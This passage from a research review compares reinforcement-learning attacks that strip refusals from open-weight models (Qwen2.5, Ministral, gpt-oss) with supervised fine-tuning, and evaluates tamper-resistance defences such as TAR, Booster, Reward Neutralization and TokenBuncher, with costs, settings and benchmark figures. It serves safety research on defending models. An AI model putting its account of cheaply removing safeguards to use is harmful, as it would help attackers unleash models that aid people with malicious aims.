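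The overlap may still be enough for some protection to carry over. The compliant answer that the attacker reinforces could resemble the harmful answers in the defence's training data, and a defence that has scrambled the hidden states for a subject should interfere with any attempt to write about it. Knowledge removal might even work better against reinforcement learning than against supervised training. If a model produces random tokens on a subject, none of its rollouts will score well, so reinforcement learning has no good answers to reinforce, whereas a supervised attacker can supply the missing text. Refusals offer less of this protection, because a refusing model can still write a compliant answer and needs to do so only occasionally for reinforcement learning to work.

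TAR's straight-through approximation assumes a smooth loss, and it is accurate only if the attack vector changes little when the starting weights change slightly. Cross-entropy on fixed answers gives the attacker a usable gradient from the first step, but with reinforcement learning the attack vector also depends on which rollouts the model happens to sample. If the model nearly always refuses and the reward records only whether it complied, most groups of rollouts leave the weights unchanged, while a rare compliant answer may change them a lot. Two simulated attacks from identical weights could therefore end with quite different weights, and a developer would need to run many attacks to estimate the average damage. Qi and colleagues showed, by shuffling the examples, that even supervised attacks are less predictable than the approximation requires.

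If TAR works mainly by making the attacker's first steps unstable, as the results of Qi and colleagues suggest, it may also be weak against training methods that limit the size of each update. GRPO does this with a clip on changes in token probabilities and a penalty for drifting from the reference copy. Neither directly limits the size of the gradients, so experiments are needed to show whether they would stabilize an attack on a TAR model.

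Qi and colleagues compare a defence's assumed limit on the attacker's budget to the ratings of burglar-resistant safes, such as one certifying that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Such a rating is useful if it states the tools and the time. TAR's developers simulated attacks of 64 steps and tested attacks of 500, but supervised attacks of 1,000 steps could overcome the defence. Steps are an even worse unit for reinforcement learning, because one GRPO step includes writing several full answers to every prompt. An attack of 100 such steps could use far more computation than a supervised attack of the same length, or the model could learn far less from it if most groups of answers contain no success. Resistance to 500 steps of supervised training therefore doesn't translate into resistance to any definite number of reinforcement-learning steps.

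Little in TAR's outer loop depends on how the simulated attacker trained. The straight-through approximation uses only the attacked weights and doesn't differentiate the attacker's loss or reward. A developer could in principle replace the 64 supervised steps with a reinforcement-learning run without changing the rest of the procedure. The attack would have to make enough progress within the inner loop to give the defence something to correct, and the developer would have to spend compute generating the model's answers at every outer step.

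## What reinforcement-learning attacks do to undefended and defended models

*Defending Against Reverse Preference Attacks is Difficult* (Rosati, Edkins and colleagues, 2024) found that an attacker could readily get past existing defences by using reinforcement learning instead of supervised training. Rosati was also the lead developer of RepNoise. Feng and colleagues, who describe the 2024 experiments as preliminary, then studied the question more systematically. They attacked models that had only ordinary safety training, then models to which they had added RepNoise, CTRAP, Booster or SEAM.

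### The two attacks at equal cost

The undefended models were the versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B that their developers had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Both attackers used BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions with answers. The supervised attacker trained on the questions and answers, and the reinforcement-learning attacker used GRPO on 4,000 of the questions, with rewards from a small classifier that rates how harmful an answer is.

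On the 7B model, the supervised attack took 1.5 GPU hours and the reinforcement-learning attack 1.67. No attack on any of the three models took more than 1.83. An attacker who instead took a raw pretrained model and taught it to follow instructions, leaving out the safety training, would need between 500 and 2,560 GPU hours, judging by three published projects that Feng and colleagues list. (Their paper is inconsistent about the supervised attacker's data. One passage gives 15,000 question-and-answer pairs, but the 500 training steps they report would only cover 4,000 pairs twice.)

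They then gave each model 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and 313 from StrongREJECT. A different classifier from the one that supplied the rewards labelled the answers, and the harmful score is the percentage it labelled unsafe. Feng and colleagues used StrongREJECT's requests but not its scoring method, so their figures are not comparable with the StrongREJECT scores that Hossain and colleagues report. They measured general ability with GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines).

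The supervised attacker tried three learning rates, the highest 50 times the lowest. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent. The last column, WMDP-evil, tests expert knowledge in a malicious context.

| Attack | Harmful score, HarmBench | Harmful score, StrongREJECT | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 5.8 | 89.4 | 70.4 | 57.2 | 15.0 |
| Supervised, lowest learning rate | 22.8 | 30.0 | 87.6 | 70.8 | 57.1 | 30.4 |
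| Supervised, middle learning rate | 38.3 | 65.5 | 33.2 | 61.0 | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| Supervised, highest learning rate | 44.0 | 68.1 | 49.4 | 52.6 | 45.8 | 11.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.0 | 78.6 | 89.2 | 72.4 | 57.1 | 65.3 |

The supervised attacker had to choose between a more harmful model and a more capable one. At the lowest learning rate, the model kept its mathematical ability but still gave safe answers to most harmful requests. The middle learning rate more than doubled the harmful score on the StrongREJECT requests, to 65.5%, but cut the GSM8K score from 89.4% to 33.2%. The reinforcement-learning attacker reached the highest harmful score, 78.6%, and left the GSM8K score at 89.2%.

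Reinforcement learning probably changes the model less than supervised fine-tuning because it trains on the model's own answers. Supervised fine-tuning uses answers from another source, and a high learning rate pushes the model hard towards their style and length. In reinforcement learning, the penalty for drifting from the reference model also limits changes to the rest of the model's behaviour.

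One fair way to compare the attacks is to apply the 10% limit that Hossain and colleagues set on loss of ability, measured with MMLU-Pro. The reinforcement-learning attack stays within this limit on all three models, with harmful scores on the StrongREJECT requests of 72.5% for Qwen2.5-3B (75.5% in another of the paper's tables), 78.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 83.7% for Ministral-8B. On Qwen2.5-7B, the only supervised attack within the limit is the one with the lowest learning rate, which reached 30.0%. On Qwen2.5-3B, every supervised attack exceeds the limit, though the gentlest does so only slightly.

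Ministral-8B is a partial exception. The gentlest supervised attack also passed on this model, reaching 69.0% while leaving the GSM8K score about where it was before the attack. Reinforcement learning was still ahead by 14 to 15 percentage points, but supervised attacks degraded Ministral-8B much less than they did the Qwen models.

The drop on GSM8K probably overstates the loss of reasoning ability. After the supervised attack at the middle learning rate, Qwen2.5-7B solved 61% of the competition problems in MATH but only 33% of the much easier word problems in GSM8K. A model that had only become worse at mathematics would not show this pattern. The attack may have changed how the model answers questions in everyday language, for instance by teaching it to reply without working through the steps. If so, an attacker might avoid much of the loss by mixing some ordinary problem-solving into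 the training data, which Feng and colleagues didn't do in their supervised attack.

Their supervised attacker was fairly weak, with three learning rates to choose from, while Hossain and colleagues searched 40 settings per attack. The most damaging attack in that search was usually jailbreak-tuning, which is supervised training on harmful data that includes tricks for getting past refusals. Supervised attackers did face a trade-off between harmfulness and capability, since allowing a 20% loss of MMLU-Pro instead of 10% produced more harmful models. But a well-tuned supervised attack can still do severe damage within the 10% limit. The experiments support the claim that reinforcement learning beats a plain supervised attack at the same cost, but nobody has shown that it beats the best supervised attack.

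The absolute harmful scores also depend on the grader. After the reinforcement-learning attack on Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier judged 45.0% of the model's answers to the HarmBench requests unsafe. Feng and colleagues also had Llama-3.1-70B rate from 0 to 10 how useful each answer would be to someone with the harmful aim, and the answers averaged 9.0. With an average that high, at most a tenth of the answers can have scored zero, so the classifier passed many answers that Llama rated as useful. Reinforcement learning still did the most damage by both measures, as the best supervised attack averaged 7.5 on Llama's ratings.

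A reinforcement-learning attack using LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B produced a harmful score of 77.6% on the StrongREJECT requests and left GSM8K accuracy at 87.8%. The better of two supervised runs, also using LoRA, produced a harmful score of 66.5% and lowered GSM8K accuracy to 35.0%. Larger models were not harder to attack, at least up to 14 billion parameters. GRPO raised the harmful score of Qwen2.5-14B from 1.0% to 78.9%.

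### What the WMDP-evil score measures

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a poor test of refusals because most of its questions sound innocent, so a safety-trained model will usually answer them. Feng and colleagues therefore built WMDP-evil, in which someone with an openly malicious purpose asks the same questions. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to change the context of each question while keeping the correct answer. In one example, a question about the safest encryption for an office's wireless network becomes a question from someone breaking into an embassy's network. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote each question again to make the malice more explicit, and the researchers kept only those that OpenAI's moderation service flagged as harmful.

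To score on WMDP-evil, a model has to know the answer and be willing to give it. Before any attack, Qwen2.5-7B scored 15.0%. Guessing among the four choices would give about 25%, so the lower score suggests that the model refused most of the time. It scored 65.3% after the reinforcement-learning attack, compared with 52.1% after the best supervised attack.

Feng and colleagues interpret this increase as a gain in harmful capability, but the model probably learned little. The reward measured how harmful an answer was, not whether it was correct, and the training questions came from a general collection of harmful requests, so the training had no obvious way to teach the model biology or chemistry. More likely, the model already had the knowledge and stopped withholding it. Its score on the original, innocently worded questions would help settle this, because it measures the model's knowledge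 on questions it has no reason to refuse.

The supervised attack with the highest learning rate shows most clearly that a model can be willing to answer harmful requests without being competent to do so. After this attack, the model wrote harmful-sounding answers to the StrongREJECT requests, with a harmful score of 68.1%, but it did worse on expert questions than before the attack, with its WMDP-evil score falling to 11.8%. An evaluation that only counted unsafe answers would have rated this attack almost as dangerous as the one with the middle learning rate, or more dangerous.

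Reinforcement learning also has a smaller advantage on this test under LoRA, where the model scored 55.0% after reinforcement learning and 50.9% after the stronger supervised attack. The gap between the two kinds of attack therefore depends on the fine-tuning method as well as the reward.

### A larger model and a harder aim

All of these models are small. The evidence at a larger scale comes from OpenAI's August 2025 work on gpt-oss-120b, which had gone through extensive safety training but no tamper-resistant training. Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all of its refusals with reinforcement learning, and report that this took only mild tuning of the training settings. Together with the results on Qwen2.5-14B, this makes it unlikely that size protects refusals.

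Removing refusals was enough to change some results greatly. The released gpt-oss scored 0% on one set of free-response questions about biological threats because it refused them all. After the anti-refusal and biology training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The released model already tried to answer questions about finding errors in laboratory protocols, and on those the trained model still scored below the experts.

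In cybersecurity, gpt-oss never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, and its score on held-out professional-level challenges rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance. In a harder test, which required a chain of steps against a simulated computer network, every model, including the trained one and OpenAI's closed model o3, scored 0% unless given hints.

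They attributed most of the failures to the model's general weaknesses as an agent. It ran out of time on slow commands, used its tools badly, and gave up on promising approaches too early. Web access barely helped. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found useful information by browsing in only 4%.

This is also one of the few cases where the same researchers tried to teach a skill with both supervised training and reinforcement learning. For the supervised training, they collected successful solutions from an internal predecessor of o3 and trained gpt-oss to imitate them. In a variant, gpt-oss first rewrote each step in its own words. Neither version helped, and none of the alternatives to reinforcement learning that they tried, including letting the model choose among several possible next steps, raised the score by more than four percentage points.

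With the same model, the same training software and an assumed budget in the millions of dollars, the training removed refusals almost completely but hardly raised the model's score on the skill challenges. The ease of removing refusals is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to add a skill. Reinforcement learning might still be able to teach an open-weight model new skills. gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning as an agent, so the easy gains were probably gone, and Wallace and colleagues concede that their set of challenges was small and left out many real-world skills.

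### Harmless training with verifiable rewards

The reinforcement-learning attackers who have removed refusals so far all rewarded harmful or compliant answers. Many people who download an open-weight model want to train it on mathematics or code and have no interest in its refusals. Supervised fine-tuning on this harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning does the same when a program checks the answers.

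One study compared six Qwen2.5 models trained with verifiable rewards, five on mathematics and one on code, with the models they were trained from. The models had 7 or 32 billion parameters. The study made the same comparison for two 32-billion-parameter models that other groups had fine-tuned on worked examples of reasoning. The test used 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets, and two automatic graders judged the answers. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning.

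Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why this should happen. They treat an answer as following one of several token paths, which are broad patterns that a response can take. A path $r$ has a fixed chance $g_x(r)$ of earning the reward on prompt $x$. If $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability of each path before training and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, then the best possible policy after training is

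$$p^\star(r\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)\,e^{g_x(r)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the probability of each path by a factor that grows with its chance of success. Safety changes only to the extent that the successful paths are also more or less safe than the others.

The formula predicts that harmless training preserves refusals and that an attacker's training destroys them. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time. If the reward is for correct mathematics, neither complying nor refusing is rewarded on this request, so both factors are 1 and the model still refuses 99% of the time. If the reward is instead 1 for complying and 0 for refusing, with $\beta=0.1$, the factor for complying is $e^{10}\approx 22{,}026$. Complying then has a weight of about 220 against 0.99 for refusing,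 so the model complies more than 99% of the time.

Cho and colleagues also derive a limit on how much safety can change when the reward and safety are related, but it gives no protection here. If training moves all the probability to a path that started at 1%, the limit is about 9.9, which is more than the largest possible change in the chance of a safe answer, 1.

Even for harmless training, the argument has a gap because it treats each prompt separately, as though the model could change its answers to mathematics problems without changing its other answers. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, which is presumably why harmless supervised training weakens refusals. Whether reinforcement learning avoids this has to be determined by experiment.

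The results varied more across models than the average suggests. The biggest improvements came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the largest prompt set (1,000 prompts from BeaverTails) before training and to between 38% and 53% afterwards. Models that already had refusal training gave harmful answers about as often as before or more often. On the same prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 14.3% to 17.1% after training on mathematics and to 14.9% after training on code. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct went from 9.9% to 15.7%, a change too large to be chance on 1,000 prompts.

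Even so, supervised training damaged the same 32-billion-parameter model much more. The two supervised models trained from it gave harmful answers to 27.5% and 50.3% of these prompts. The comparison is imperfect because other groups trained the supervised models, on different data. Still, "mostly intact" fairly describes refusals after harmless training with verifiable rewards.

For a developer, the reward matters more than the algorithm. GRPO with a reward for harmful answers removed refusals in under two GPU hours, whereas GRPO with a reward for correct mathematics left most of them in place. A defence that blocked all reinforcement learning would also block one of the ways customers can improve a model with relatively little loss of refusals. Someone who wants to add a skill and remove refusals can't count on harmless training to do both, and would probably have to remove the refusals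 in a separate step.

### Four defences against four algorithms

Feng and colleagues applied RepNoise, CTRAP, Booster and SEAM to the three models from their first comparison, then attacked each defended model with four reinforcement-learning algorithms. The algorithms differ mainly in how they calculate whether an answer scored better than expected. GRPO and RLOO compare its score with those of other answers to the same prompt, but only GRPO divides the difference by the spread of the scores. PPO trains a second network to predict the score. REINFORCE++ takes one answer per prompt and compares scores across prompts.

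The next table gives the harmful scores for Qwen2.5-7B on the StrongREJECT requests, in per cent. The last column shows how much each defence lowered the model's GSM8K score before any attack.

| Defence | No attack | PPO | GRPO | RLOO | REINFORCE++ | GSM8K before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 70.0 | 79.9 | 89.4 |
| RepNoise | 1.9 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 66.5 | 85.0 | 77.0 |
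| CTRAP | 0.0 | 76.7 | 68.7 | 55.6 | 69.7 | 60.2 |
| Booster | 0.0 | 70.9 | 57.2 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 69.0 |
| SEAM | 6.1 | 70.9 | 71.9 | 66.1 | 61.7 | 36.4 |

None of the defences kept the model safe. RepNoise made almost no difference. CTRAP and SEAM lowered the harmful score by about eight percentage points on average across the four algorithms, and Booster lowered it by about 19. But an attacker can choose the algorithm, and under PPO all four defended models scored within four points of the undefended one. The results for the other two models were similar, and on Ministral-8B the CTRAP model was slightly more harmful than the undefended model after the GRPO attack (85.6% against 83.7%).

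RLOO usually did the least damage, and the difference was largest for CTRAP and Booster. This may be partly because RLOO, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the earlier example with rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, GRPO gave the best answer an advantage of 1.73, whereas RLOO would give it only 0.1. If a defence leaves the attacker only small differences in reward, only GRPO magnifies them. The pattern is weaker on Ministral-8B, so this explanation is tentative.

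The protection also disappeared quickly. Feng and colleagues tracked how harmful the models' answers were during the attacks, and report that the four defences had lost all their effect after at most 50 steps, which is less than one GPU hour at the pace of the full attack on the 7B model. This claim is a little too strong for Booster, which still had lower harmful scores than the undefended model at the end of three of the four attacks. The difference might be because the tracking used the prompts on which the attacker was training, while the table uses new ones.

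CTRAP and SEAM are meant to make a model lose its abilities along with its safety, which should keep its WMDP-evil score low after an attack. But the GRPO attack raised the score of the CTRAP version of Qwen2.5-7B from 7.5% to 53.4%, and the SEAM version scored 53.3% after the attack. The undefended model reached 65.4%. Both defences assume that the attacker trains the model on given answers, so reinforcement learning may not trigger this loss of abilities.

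Booster did best here too, with 38.5%, but lower scores on WMDP-evil don't necessarily mean that a defence resisted the attack, because the defences had already damaged the models. Booster cut Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU-Pro score from 57.2% to 44.2%, and CTRAP cut it to 27.6%. A model that has lost general knowledge will answer fewer WMDP-evil questions correctly, whatever the attacker does. The defended models had also become less useful in ordinary conversation. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 98.4% of the harmless ones. It complied with 75.6% after Booster, 59.6% after SEAM and 44.4% after RepNoise.

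Damage this severe may mean that the defences were not working properly before the attack. Feng and colleagues ran each one with its developers' default settings and did not tune it for the new models. SEAM looks especially suspect, because on the 7B model it left the harmful score before any attack slightly above that of the undefended model and cut the GSM8K score from 89.4% to 36.4%. It had worked far better for Kuo and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, which refused almost every harmful request until they attacked it. A better-tuned version might have done better against reinforcement learning. Someone with an interest in SEAM would probably have looked for one, but Feng and colleagues were comparing the four defences with their own, which trains the model to leave reinforcement learning nothing to select from.

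The comparison also has no supervised attack on the same defended models, so it shows that the defences failed against reinforcement learning but not that they failed because the attacker used it. Other researchers have broken RepNoise with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and SEAM without any fine-tuning. These four defences may simply be weak, and reinforcement learning may be just another attack that gets past them. Either way, the results give developers a reason not to rely on these defences.

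Feng and colleagues did not test TAR, which simulates longer attacks than the defences they compared. Including it would have made the test stronger. A search found no test of TAR, or of any other defence that uses meta-learning, against a reinforcement-learning attacker. The most similar defence they tested is Booster, which simulates a single harmful step during safety training. Booster did better than the other three, which might mean that even a short supervised simulation helps a little against reinforcement learning, but its loss of general ability makes this hard to judge.

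Testing whether TAR preserves refusals under reinforcement-learning attacks might not add much. Hossain and colleagues broke 21 models without reinforcement learning, including a TAR model, so an attacker who only wants compliance already has another method.

For removed knowledge, TAR's better results against supervised attackers make the missing reinforcement-learning test more important. The attack that Feng and colleagues used would not suit this test, because its reward came from a classifier of harmful text. An attacker who wanted the facts would need questions with an answer key and a model that still gets some of the answers right. After TAR, Llama-3-8B scored close to chance on the biosecurity questions, but a guess on a multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time. A reward for correct answers would therefore not be scarce, but it would often go to lucky guesses, and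 nobody has yet reported whether enough signal remains to bring the knowledge back.

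## Defences that take away the signal reinforcement learning needs

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of rollouts that all earn the same reward, so a developer could try to make a model's answers to harmful requests too similar for any scorer to rank. Two published defences attempt this. Reward Neutralization trains the model to refuse in as few words as possible, and TokenBuncher trains it to give each word in its refusals a probability close to one. Unlike TAR, neither simulates an attack during training.

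### Refusals too short to grade

An ordinary refusal can help an attacker because it often includes other content that a reward model can score. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked for help breaking into wireless networks. At the start of a GRPO attack, the model simply refused, and a reward model rated the answer 0 out of 10 for harmfulness. After 10 steps it still refused but added some general tips, which scored 2. After 20 steps it complied and scored 9. The attacker did not have to wait for a rare compliant answer, because some refusals already scored higher than others.

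Reward Neutralization is meant to prevent this. The developer runs GRPO on harmful requests with a reward that is highest for a bare refusal and lower for any explanation or technical detail, even if the model ultimately refuses. Cao trained separately on biochemical hazards and cybercrime, using 60 to 80 prompts and at most 120 steps for each. The reward levelled off after 60 to 80 steps.

Cao states the goal as a condition on the defended model $\pi$. For every harmful prompt $x$ and every reward $r$ that an attacker might choose,

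$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)]\approx\text{a low constant}.$$

GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, so the defence has to make rewards equal within each group of answers, not just low on average. An attacker can reward any difference in wording, so only identical answers get equal rewards under every possible reward function. Short refusals come closer to being identical because there are fewer ways to write them.

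Cao tested the defence by attacking three models with 200 steps of GRPO, sampling 16 rollouts per prompt, and used 20 new prompts for each subject. The table gives the average harmfulness, from 0 to 10, at five points in the attack.

| Model | Defence | Before attack | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Reward Neutralization | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
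| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reward Neutralization | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B | None | 0.3 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Ministral-8B | Reward Neutralization | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After 200 steps the undefended models scored between 7 and 9, while no defended model ever scored above 2. Cao writes that standard models collapse within 50 steps, which is true of Llama and Ministral but not of Qwen. The defended Qwen model is the least reassuring of the three because its score was still rising when the attack ended.

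This is a small study by one independent researcher, with 20 test prompts per subject. Cao used the same scoring criteria to reward the attack and to measure its success, and did not report how much the attacker's rewards varied within a group, which is what the defence has to shrink. Cao also reported no results on whether the defended models kept their ordinary abilities, refused harmless requests or remained trainable. One sample answer suggests that a low score doesn't always mean a refusal. After 185 attack steps, a defended model answered a question about making a toxic gas with "As a responsible Bulletin Premiere Saved." The undefended model's answer to the same question was repetitive nonsense, so the attack itself may have damaged both models. The attack's learning rate was five times the one Feng and colleagues used.

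### Why certainty limits learning

TokenBuncher is the defence that Feng and colleagues built after finding that the earlier ones failed. It uses entropy to measure how alike a model's answers are. At each position the model gives every possible next token $v$ a probability $p(v)$, and the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v).$$

If the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. If it gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.056. If it gives one token a probability of 1, the entropy is zero and every sample is the same.

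Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for 1,000 GRPO steps on the word problems in GSM8K, and the entropy of its answers fell as its accuracy rose. Reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a model's answers because it trains the model away from those that score badly. The researchers therefore proposed reducing the variety of a model's answers to harmful requests in advance, while it still refuses them.

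They support this with a theorem about the size of the attacker's gradient. The attacker maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\left[R(q,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q)}\right],$$

where $q$ is a harmful request, $R$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting from the reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The theorem has three assumptions. The reward never exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, and the logarithm of the ratio never exceeds $\kappa$. The third assumption concerns the logits, the raw scores that a softmax function converts into probabilities. A small change in the weights may change the logits by at most a factor $L$. Then

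$$\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|\le C\sqrt{\bar H(\pi_\theta)},\qquad C=L\,(R_{\max}+\beta\kappa),$$

where $\bar H$ is the average entropy of the model's answers to the attacker's requests.

In the proof, the gradient is the average, over the answers that the model samples, of the bracket in $J$ times $\nabla\ln\pi(y)$. For a softmax, the derivative of $\ln\pi(y)$ with respect to the logits is $e_y-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the list of all the probabilities and $e_y$ is a list with 1 in the place of the sampled answer and 0 everywhere else. When the model is nearly certain of $y$, these two lists are nearly the same, so the derivative is close to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the gradient with respect to the logits is at most $(R_{\max}+\beta\kappa)\sqrt{1-\sum_y\pi(y)^2}$. Since $1-\sum_y\pi(y)^2\le 1-e^{-H}\le H$, the entropy $H$ can replace the expression under the root.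 Multiplying by $L$ then gives the limit for the gradient with respect to the weights.

Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01, and the attacker gives a reward of 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. The entropy is 0.056, so without $L$ and the penalty, the limit on the gradient's length is $\sqrt{0.056}\approx 0.24$. That is about 17 times the actual length of the gradient with respect to the logits, which is 0.014. Because the limit scales with the square root of the entropy, cutting the limit to a tenth takes a hundredfold reduction in entropy.

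AdamW, the optimizer in both papers' attacks, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a small but consistent gradient can still move the weights at close to the usual speed. GRPO also rescales the rewards. The defence is therefore strongest when most groups contain identical answers and so produce no signal. The theorem describes only the beginning of an attack, because it assumes the model is still close to the reference copy.

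The length of the answer also matters, because the proof treats a whole answer as a single choice, while TokenBuncher reduces the average entropy per token, and token entropies add up. A 300-token refusal with an average entropy of 0.01 per token has a total entropy of 3, about as varied as a choice among 20 equally likely answers ($e^3\approx 20$). A 20-token refusal with the same average would have a total of only 0.2. A model that is both brief and certain would leave an attacker less variety than one trained for either property alone.

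None of this hinders a supervised attacker. The limit depends on the model sampling its own answers, and a supervised attacker supplies them.

### What direct minimisation missed

The simplest way to apply the idea is to let the model answer a set of harmful requests and then adjust its weights to lower the average entropy of those answers. Feng and colleagues tried this first and called it direct entropy minimization. After a GRPO attack, Qwen2.5-7B with this defence had a harmful score of 42.5% on the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 78.6% without it. On HarmBench, the defence lowered the score by only 4.5 points, to 40.5%.

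The reason was poor generalisation. During the first ten steps of an attack on the 3B model, most rollouts from the defended model earned similar low rewards, but a noticeable minority earned positive ones, which indicate harmful content. The model had become certain of refusing the developer's requests but was less certain of refusing some of the attacker's. A few harmful responses are enough for reinforcement learning to amplify.

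Direct minimisation also did little to reduce the model's abilities once it complied. After the attack, the 7B model defended this way scored 56.4% on WMDP-evil, a set of expert questions with malicious framing, compared with 65.3% for the undefended model. Feng and colleagues therefore wanted a defence that would generalise to new requests and damage the model's abilities if an attacker overcame it.

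### Entropy as a reward, and noise underneath

To improve generalisation, TokenBuncher uses reinforcement learning for the defence as well. The model samples four answers to each harmful request, and GRPO reinforces those with the lowest entropy. For harmless requests the reward is highest when the model's predictions stay close to those of the original model. Together, the reward is

$$R(q,y)=\begin{cases}-\bar H(y\mid q) & \text{if } q \text{ is harmful},\\[2pt] -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid q)\big) & \text{if } q \text{ is harmless},\end{cases}$$

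where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictions have moved. Feng and colleagues argue that sampling exposes the defence to unusual answers, which a fixed dataset would miss. Their results support this, although they did not compare the two approaches side by side in one table. On Qwen2.5-7B, entropy as a reward held the harmful score after a GRPO attack to 2.2% on the StrongREJECT requests without any further mechanism, compared with 42.5% for direct minimisation.

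The reward measures how certain the model is, not whether its answer is safe, so it relies on the model already refusing. If a model usually complies with a request, lowering the entropy could make it comply more reliably.

The other mechanism, the Token Noiser, deals with what lies beneath the refusal. A model that is nearly certain of the word that begins a refusal still ranks all the other words, and the words that begin a compliant answer may be near the top of that ranking. When an attack weakens the refusal, those words take over. The Token Noiser scrambles the ranking by training the model towards a target that gives the refusal's token $y_t^\star$ a probability of $1-\lambda$ and divides the remaining $\lambda$ at random among all other tokens:

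$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TN}}=\sum_{t}\Big[-(1-\lambda)\ln p_\theta(y_t^\star\mid q,y_{<t})-\lambda\sum_{v\neq y_t^\star}\tilde z_v\ln p_\theta(v\mid q,y_{<t})\Big].$$

The developer gets the shares $\tilde z_v$ by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each token and dividing each number by the total, so that the shares add up to 1.

Feng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01. With a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's, each of the other tokens would get a probability of about one in 13 million, whether it begins a compliant answer or has nothing to do with the request. An attack that lowers the probability of refusing then raises the probability of many unrelated tokens, and the model writes gibberish. The noise is redrawn at each step and the loss is linear in the target, so the noise largely averages out to an even spread over the other tokens. The protection seems to come more from flattening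 the ranking of these tokens than from any particular pattern of noise.

The two objectives pull against each other, since spreading even 1% of the probability over a whole vocabulary raises the entropy. With the Llama 3 vocabulary, the target would have an entropy of about 0.17 per token. Instead of adding the two losses with weights that would need tuning, TokenBuncher alternates between them:

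$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha_e\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}+(1-\alpha_e)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TN}},$$

$$\alpha_e=\begin{cases}1 & e\le\lfloor E/8\rfloor,\\ (e-\lfloor E/8\rfloor)\bmod 2 & e>\lfloor E/8\rfloor.\end{cases}$$

Here $e$ is the current step and $E$ the total. Feng and colleagues trained for 200 steps, using only the entropy reward for the first 25 to establish confident refusals. After that, every other step trained on the noise, for a total of 113 entropy steps and 87 noise steps. They alternated at every step because they expected longer cycles to make the model forget what it had just learned. The training data were 10,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails and 800 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions. The noise steps used only the harmful requests.

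### What the defence achieved

Feng and colleagues attacked the defended models with the four algorithms that had defeated the earlier defences. They report an average harmful score of 0.28%, but the 24 scores they list, for three models on two sets of requests, average about 0.6%. The highest is 1.9%, so the discrepancy doesn't matter in practice. The table gives harmful scores on the StrongREJECT requests after the most damaging of the four attacks. The last two models were attacked only with GRPO.

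| Model | Undefended, after attack | TokenBuncher, after attack | GSM8K, undefended, no attack | GSM8K, TokenBuncher, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.2% | 1.0% | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 1.3% | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 86.3% | 1.9% | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.9% | 0.3% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.0% | 12.5% | 74.0% | 75.8% |

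This is a far better result than any of the earlier defences achieved under the same attacks, and the models lost little of their usefulness. On the three smaller models, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro changed by less than two points. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 96.0% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 98.4% before the defence, a much smaller drop than the earlier defences had caused. Its scores hardly changed on a test of creative thinking, which requires varied answers.

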